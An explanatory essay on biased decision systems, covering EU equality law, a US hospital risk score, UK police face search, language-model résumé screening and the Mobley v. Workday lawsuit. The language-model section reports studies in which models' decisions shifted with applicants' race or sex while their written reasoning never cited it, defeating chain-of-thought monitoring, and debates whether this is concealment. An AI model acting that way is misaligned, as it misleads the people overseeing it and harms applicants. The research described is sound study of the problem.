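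The applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the logistics company without waiting for any of these dates, because the Act doesn't displace older equality laws (Recital 45). EU directives from 2000 and 2006, which member states have written into national law, ban discrimination in hiring on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also ban indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact, unless the employer can justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude her, and the company can't defend itself merely by saying that it bought the software.

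If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Those facts are hard for her to get because the only rejection she has seen is her own. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directives didn't entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could be one of the facts that support a presumption.

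The Act should eventually make this easier. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision about them using a high-risk system. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so until then an employer could argue that it owes no explanation. National equality bodies also have a right to see documents that companies create under the Act, though vendors of hiring tools don't have to create most of those documents yet. The Omnibus now requires equality bodies to request them through the market surveillance authority. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under national law to question an employer directly, which is probably quicker for an applicant rejected in 2026.

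## A hospital risk score and a police face search: wrong target or lack of skill

Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by the cause of a bad output, which the EU's rules for hiring tools largely ignore. Researchers have measured two biased systems closely enough to test this distinction. A score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care did its task well, but the task was badly chosen. The software British police use to search custody photographs has a sensible task but does it worse for some people's faces than for others'.

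### Equal costs, unequal illness

Many American hospitals run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

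Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured medical need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. The software instead predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on black patients because they had less access to care.

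Better predictions of cost would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to the costs of a white patient but only $1,500 to those of a black patient, who sees doctors less often. A white patient with three illnesses and a black patient with four would both cost $6,000, so software that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score. If the program admitted everyone expected to cost at least $6,000, it would admit a white patient with three illnesses but not an equally ill black patient.

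The real software predicted costs equally well for black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of health data. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of those predictions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that bias fell 84% when the researchers changed the target, so that the score was no longer based exclusively on future cost or exclusively on the chance of future illness. These results come from one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

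### Who got the target wrong

The hospital score resembles specification gaming, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt pushes the dirt under a rug. The software predicted cost well but was bad at finding the sickest patients. It was trained to predict cost, so the cause of the harm was intrinsic under DeepMind's test. The designers presumably wouldn't endorse passing over sick patients because those patients had struggled to see a doctor, so on that reading the score was misaligned.

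"Gaming" is an odd word for what the hospital software did, though. It predicted costs because its designers built it to, and anyone who knew about unequal access to care could have foreseen the result. The robot's behavior, by contrast, was something its designers hadn't thought of.

Other researchers put more of the blame on people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classifies the case as "label bias", a fault that arises when developers define and design a model. It suggests that developers ask whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *AI health literacy* spreads the blame further, to data scientists who may not have realised what a cost target would do, compliance teams who may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians who may have taken a low score at face value.

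*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* instead treats the case as evidence that training data can be a source of bias. That is true in a sense, but it could lead an engineer to look for errors in the cost records, which may have accurately shown what hospitals spent. The mistake was to use that spending as a measure of need.

Calling this a human design error is consistent with DeepMind's definition, because misaligned systems often result from designers' errors. But applying the definition requires knowing what the designers wanted. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says that the care programs aim to enrol patients with complex needs, and for that purpose cost was the wrong target. An insurer might instead want to find expensive patients to save money. The same software, built for that insurer, would not have been misaligned,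 though black patients would have lost the same places.

Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, but it is unclear how far the industry followed. *Risk scores* still describes such tools as often designed to predict future spending, but it does so while introducing the 2019 case and doesn't survey current products. Hospitals can at least check a target with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets. It reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of its data, were enough to identify the least biased target.

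### The police software and 401 volunteers

Britain's Police National Database contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and software made by Cognitec looks for similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, and a trained user and an investigating officer must review any match.

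The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that the government commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It built a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, black and white people. Testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph they had added to the database. They ran another 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph wasn't there, and these searches should have returned nobody.

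The software scores how similar each photograph is to the submitted image, and a threshold hides candidates with low scores. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also return strangers whenever the right person was not in the database. In the table, "found" is the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database. For each group of people searched for, the other columns give the share of searches that returned a stranger when the right person was not in the database.

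| Threshold | Found, all groups | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

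At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. By age, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women at certain settings. That fits the 0.80 row, but the ratio is uncertain. The test included roughly 800 searches for white women absent from the database, so their 0.1% rate is probably a single false match. The gap between white people and the other two groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

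The ratio is also a poor guide to which threshold is worst. At a threshold of 0.70, black women's rate is only about five times white women's, but seven in ten searches for an absent black woman return a stranger. Raising the threshold makes errors rarer for everyone but increases the ratio between the two groups.

A false match harms the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the groups police search for affect who is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the demographic mix of the people who would be top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally for all six groups, 37% of these people would be black women. If the searches followed police arrests, the figure would fall to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches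 can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But black women made up only about 1% of the arrests it used, so 9% is still disproportionately high.

### The setting police went back to

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change, a month after the order by Wilding and Boffey's account. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, describing a later inspection, says the council informed chief constables of the change in November 2024 and then lowered the threshold the same month.

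Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The forces' complaint was understandable, but the council's figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If the person in a CCTV image has never been in custody, any match is false, and losing it is a benefit. Some of the lost matches probably were correct, because images from real investigations are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were generally good. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so a threshold that loses few correct matches in its test might lose many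 in practice.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Judging by the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, searches for black women who were not in the database returned someone else at least 9.9% of the time.

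The software's difficulty in telling some people apart is a weakness of the model, and changing the threshold does not fix it. At 0.90, the weakness led to missed matches instead. The software found the right person in 87% of searches for black people, 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people. But police choose the threshold, which affects how often the software lists a stranger as a suspect. They returned to the lower threshold knowing that this would happen more often for some groups.

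The decision to lower the threshold doesn't fit DeepMind's categories well. Each false match may be the software's mistake, but the people who made the decision knew the likely consequences. It isn't misuse either, because they didn't intend to misidentify anyone. The MIT AI Risk Repository's coding fits it better, as an intentional harm with a human cause, because police expected the false matches.

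Police defend the searches by saying that people check every match. According to the Home Office, matches are intelligence rather than evidence, and officers must look for corroboration before acting. Wilding and Boffey report that, by November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. However, in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS inspectors found that some less experienced investigators didn't understand the need for corroboration. Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identification. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

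False matches can lead to arrests. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested at home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage from Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. It isn't clear whether the national database's software was involved.

### Thin data or missing skill

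People already knew that face software was more accurate for some groups than for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by sex did worst on darker-skinned women.

At first, the police software's error looks like a clear mistake under DeepMind's definition. A perfect face matcher would never return a stranger, whereas the hospital score would pass over sick black patients even if it predicted cost perfectly. The police software lacked the skill to tell two women apart, so it didn't "know" that the match was false. DeepMind's paper treats the glue-on-pizza advice the same way.

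Suppose Cognitec had trained the software on very few black women. Having too little data would be a flaw in the training process, and so an intrinsic reason for the false matches. Cognitec would hardly endorse that reason, so the software would be misaligned. The software would also lack the skill because it had too little data, so the definition permits either answer.

The National Physical Laboratory measured performance but did not examine the training data, so a lack of data is only a guess at the cause here. The guess is common. Kusner and Loftus, in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, write that if software struggles to detect black people's faces, its developers probably trained it largely on white people.

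The test results cast doubt on a simple version of this explanation. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 0.4% for black men, 5.3% for Asian men and 9.9% for black women. A general shortage of black faces wouldn't easily explain the low rate for black men, though a shortage of black women's faces might explain the high rate for black women.

Cognitec could test this by retraining the same software with many more photographs of black women. If the gap closed, the likely cause would be too little data. But an engineer could just as fairly say that the software had gained a skill it lacked. The experiment would identify the cause, but we still wouldn't know whether to call the original fault misalignment or a mistake.

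### Choosing a repair

For the face search, this ambiguity does little practical harm, because collecting better data is a sensible remedy under either label. Mislabeling the hospital score's failure would be more harmful, because a vendor that thought its software lacked skill might collect millions more cost records and predict the wrong thing more accurately.

The hospital score needs a new target. A count of diagnosed illnesses is closer to medical need than cost is, but people who rarely see a doctor also have fewer diagnoses. Lowering the cut-off would admit more patients of both races, if the program had room for them. A lower cut-off for black patients alone could offset the difference in spending, but it would treat patients differently because of race. The hospital could also abandon the score and let doctors choose the patients, though doctors may be biased too.

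The face search doesn't need a new target. The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, made by Idemia, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government now plans to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027.

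Until then, police could raise the threshold again. In the laboratory test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false-match rate for black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of correct matches found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. Police would have to repeat that comparison on their own images before relying on it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch argues that police shouldn't continue using the current algorithm at biased settings and with so few safeguards.

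Police could also stop using face searches altogether, but it is hard to say how much they would lose. According to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had clearly improved their performance. New Statesman reports that London's Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, and that software accounted for only 2,126 of them. Officers might have recognised some of those 2,126 anyway, but perhaps not many.

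Essex Police has paused a different system, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, because of possible accuracy and bias problems. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes a Cambridge University study in which that system was significantly more likely to correctly identify black participants than other participants. The National Physical Laboratory also found that it matched black men most often, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the Cambridge result is right, the system is more likely to catch a wanted black person than a wanted white person, even if it never makes a false match. Training it on more black faces, which might help on the national database, could widen this gap.

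## Language models that favour some job applicants without saying so

The hospital score and the police software give no reasons for their outputs, but many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary English, before they answer. Some AI safety researchers hope to catch harmful behaviour by monitoring these passages. This would have failed in experiments on résumé screening, where an applicant's race or sex changed the models' decisions but their written reasoning never mentioned it. The case for calling bias an alignment problem is strongest when the bias is hidden in this way.

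### One résumé, several names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns on each résumé, to signal a different race or gender. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The mildest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups.

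With a short, generic prompt, these instructions seemed to work. The gap in interview rates between black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more like real hiring by adding an employer's name, the job's location and text from the employer's careers page. With Meta's page in the prompt, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

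The largest gaps were about 12 points, and all of them favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page do not appear to explain the bias, which stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted them. It also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

These prompts still differed from real hiring. They included information about company culture but hardly any description of the job, and all the résumés came from one industry. The experiment is better evidence that a bias test can miss a large gap than of how large the gap would be at any particular employer.

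### Different reasons for the same career

In one pair of responses, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé. Both times it noted that a military background might not suit a private technology company and that the résumé's format could be better. Williams's 20 years of experience outweighed these concerns, but the same concerns were among the reasons for rejecting Baker. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to object.

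Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no response that gave race or sex as a reason, out of more than 1,000 according to their LessWrong post, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found neither given as a reason there. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, a study of five models and eleven kinds of bias, also found that bias in the reasoning was a poor guide to bias in the answer, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

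### Editing race out of the activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the open models' activations, the same internal numbers that researchers use to train a probe. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about black and white people, and record its activations.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction, *u*, along which the activations vary with race.
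3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move each activation to the midpoint along *u* and leave the rest of it alone.

For an activation *h*, the last step is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

If scenarios about black people average 3 along the direction and those about white people average 1, the midpoint is 2. A résumé with a value of 2.8 and one with a value of 1.3 are both set to 2, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and for every piece of text the model processed.

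Editing cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The prompts included anti-bias instructions both with and without editing. When the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, the unedited models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. An edit derived from entirely different scenarios reduced that gap too, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

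As a side effect, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this rise. The two groups are the same size, so raising white candidates' rate to close a 12-point gap would raise the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

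Employers who use a commercial model through its maker's website can't edit its activations, so only the developer can apply the remedy. Karvonen and Marks didn't compare editing with further training, which a developer might find easier.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Tests limited to race and sex miss biases based on other traits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such biases. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes traits that might affect a decision. For each trait, the system then writes two versions of many applications, one with the trait and one without, and the model under test decides on both. The system reports an "unverbalised bias" if the trait shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model under test cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

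They ran the search on seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with black-sounding names or similar cues, mostly by 3 to 5 points. They found no bias in favour of men or the racial majority on any task. The hiring test used Karvonen and Marks's résumés, so it confirms their result with a new method but not with new applicants.

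The search also found biases that few people would have thought to test for. The model QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job description had no language requirement. Two Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in the neutral sense and leave others to decide which of these preferences are unfair.

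Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics most often. It brought up one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The system counts this as a mention, so it can fail to flag a model that dismisses race in its reasoning but is still influenced by it.

### Names help, dialect hurts

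Older models could be biased the other way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates and required yes-or-no answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured black ones. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe the change as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

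Gao and colleagues also found much smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black names by 0.4 points in their study and by at least 6 in Karvonen and Marks's. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues named the employer but didn't add its careers page. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds mostly small preferences for women. The one exception is a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations followed the gendered language of the job advertisements, so the wording of the task may affect the direction of the bias.

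The largest gap disadvantages black applicants, and it depends on how they write. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models for yes-or-no judgments about short texts. He changed the name in a biography in one experiment, and in another he wrote the same self-introduction in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated people with black names as more hireable on average, but rated writers of the dialect as less hireable.

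| Study | Signal of race or sex | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, pronouns, colleges | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, hiring | Mostly names and pronouns | Black and female candidates, mostly by 3 to 5 points |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Names | White and male candidates, by about 2 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Names | Black candidates by up to 3 points and women by up to 5.8, or neither |
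| Törnberg, biographies | Names | Black people, by 3 points on average |
| Törnberg, self-introductions | Dialect | Writers of standard English, by 31 points on average |

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores, so developers have a reason to train against a gap between them, and may have overcorrected. Few auditors test dialect. The same models that rated people with black names as more hireable also tended to rate them as less self-disciplined, which fits a narrow correction better than a broad one. But the dialect result rests on 15 pairs of introductions, and some of the gap may come from models penalising informal writing in a job application.

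*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge writers by their dialect. It borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in standard English, and compared the adjectives and jobs the models associated with the writers. GPT-4 produced words such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans, but words such as "aggressive" when given the dialect without any mention of race. All the models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the results.

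*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports results from imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. Models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases when the defendant wrote in the dialect and 22.8% when the defendant did not. No court works like this, but the models treated defendants who wrote in the dialect more harshly in both tests.

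Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of its answers. The training made the model's words more favourable when it was asked about African Americans: the score rose from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. It barely changed the score for writers of the dialect, which went from −1.1 to −1.0.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on judgments related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Most experiments show a model one text at a time, whereas recruiters usually compare applicants. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested both arrangements and found more bias when models compared texts.

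### The case for misalignment, and the case against

Google DeepMind defines misalignment as harm that a system causes for internal reasons its designers wouldn't endorse. The case for calling this bias misalignment is fairly strong under that definition. The cause is in the model, since the two versions of a résumé were otherwise identical. The editing experiment also provides stronger evidence than a probe, because changing the model's information about race changed who got an interview.

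It is less certain whether developers would reject the bias. Karvonen and Marks say that AI companies have put substantial effort into the problem, and the models' good results on simple tests support this. But one commenter reports that Rohin Shah, first author on DeepMind's paper, marked his disagreement with that claim. Another argues that a small bias against white men may suit the companies, because the opposite bias would cause a scandal. That is speculation about motives, and a third commenter replies that employers still need a tool they can use legally.

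A stronger argument that developers would object is that one of the prompts told the models not to discriminate in either direction. Even a company that did not mind which way the bias ran would probably not want its model to disobey a customer's explicit instruction and then give reasons that leave out what changed the decision.

The case against is that these experiments don't show a model pursuing a goal or trying to hide one. Learned associations are enough to explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues trace prejudice against a dialect to web text that mocks or disparages its speakers, and point out that developers filter out open racism but not this kind of text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters also remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, and the models that score answers during later training often give it lower scores.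 The preference for black names could be a similar by-product, if raters rewarded answers that seemed to help minorities.

A model doesn't need a motive to leave out its reasons, either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that, asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, sometimes answer yes to both and argue plausibly for each, though the questions involve nothing embarrassing to conceal. Presumably, very few of the hiring decisions in a model's training data cite race, so the model could leave race out of its explanations simply by imitating them.

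DeepMind's definition requires neither a goal nor concealment, so hidden bias still belongs in the category despite this objection. The objection does make these results weaker evidence that models scheme. Karvonen and Marks don't claim that models scheme, and they write that it is unclear whether a model "knows" it is biased. Whether the bias is a learned association or deception matters to developers, because they could find and correct a learned association as a fault but would have to distrust much else that a deceptive model wrote.

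### Telling concealment from habit

More audits of the same kind won't decide between these readings, because the method identifies in the same way a bias that a model is hiding and one it has merely failed to mention. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to be biased and to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and their system caught it in 34 of 40 cases.

A more informative experiment would be to tell a model in one condition that a discrimination lawyer will check its reasoning, and in another that nobody will see it. If the model cited race much more often when told its reasoning was private, that would be evidence of concealment. If it cited race equally rarely in both conditions, habit would be the better explanation, though a model that treated the setup as a test might behave the same way.

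Researchers could test whether the model has a goal by giving it other ways to help the applicants it favours, such as choosing their interview questions or revising the scoring rules. A model with the goal of getting more black people hired should use several of these. Törnberg's results already count against that goal, since a model with it would be unlikely to mark down people who write in African American English.

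The most direct evidence would come from finding a component inside the model that keeps race out of the written reasoning, switching it off, and checking whether race then appears as a reason. Karvonen and Marks found hints that features related to race and sex are active in the later layers while the model writes reasoning that mentions neither. They report this in an appendix and warn that they tested few models and may have picked out patterns that suited them.

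## One vendor for many employers, and software set to reject older applicants

The résumé experiments tested one model at a time, but a job-seeker applies to many employers, and several of them may use the same software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are suing Workday, a vendor of such software, in federal court in California. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

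Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another employer rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there. He sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring. Looking only at qualifications is a better defense against a charge of disparate treatment than against one of disparate impact, because a qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait.

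### Why a software vendor can be liable

US employment law forbids discrimination by an "employer", and Workday argued it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Lin (2024) rejected that argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, so a company that takes over something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates, can itself be liable. At that stage she had to assume Mobley's factual claims were true. He had plausibly alleged that Workday's software recommended some people and rejected others, rather than just applying rules that employers had written.

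Lin ruled that Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, which finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he hadn't alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, since they don't require intent.

To show why vendors need to be liable, Lin imagined a vendor that secretly sets its tool to screen out anyone who attended a historically black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

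### Fifteen thousand applicants, together or separately

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. The test at this stage was lenient, and passing it meant only that potential members would receive a notice. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

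In June 2026 the judge let most of the amended suit proceed. It includes a claim that the software screens people by proxies such as employment gaps, which could disadvantage people who have been ill.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, so that each member would have to sue alone. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

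Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If so, the plaintiffs haven't yet measured the disparity they are suing over, though Lin has suggested using graduation years as a stand-in for age.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. It would be a strong point if the rejection rates were also the same in both groups.

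### Ten employers with one screen

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming. If a region plants a single crop, one disease can wipe it out.

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one identical screen, it is 30%. Applicants get an average of three rejections either way, but with the shared screen, 30% of them get ten and the rest get none.

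Real employers don't decide independently, because they look for some of the same things. Suppose a fifth of applicants are poorly qualified, and each employer rejects 90% of them and 15% of everyone else. Each employer still rejects 30% overall, but about 7% of applicants are rejected by all ten, even though the employers share no software. So the figure of 6 in a million exaggerates the contrast, and finding people whom every employer rejects doesn't prove that a shared model is at fault.

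### Different models, similar errors

Buying from different vendors may not help much if their models make the same errors. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues studied whether machine-learning systems that share components tend to produce similar outcomes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on more than 350 language models. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

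Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable.

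Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented profiles, and asked which person to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

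Most of that rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But after post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. Since the researchers varied only the graduation date to signal age, differences in qualifications can't explain that gap. Eight of the ten models treated older applicants worse after post-training than before. The models mostly favoured black and female applicants, as in the earlier résumé experiments, so an audit limited to race and sex could have missed the bias against older applicants.

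The profiles were much shorter than real résumés, and the models were small enough to run on a single processor. None of the models was Workday's, so the study isn't evidence for Mobley's claim. But it does make the kind of bias he alleges more plausible in hiring software built on language models.

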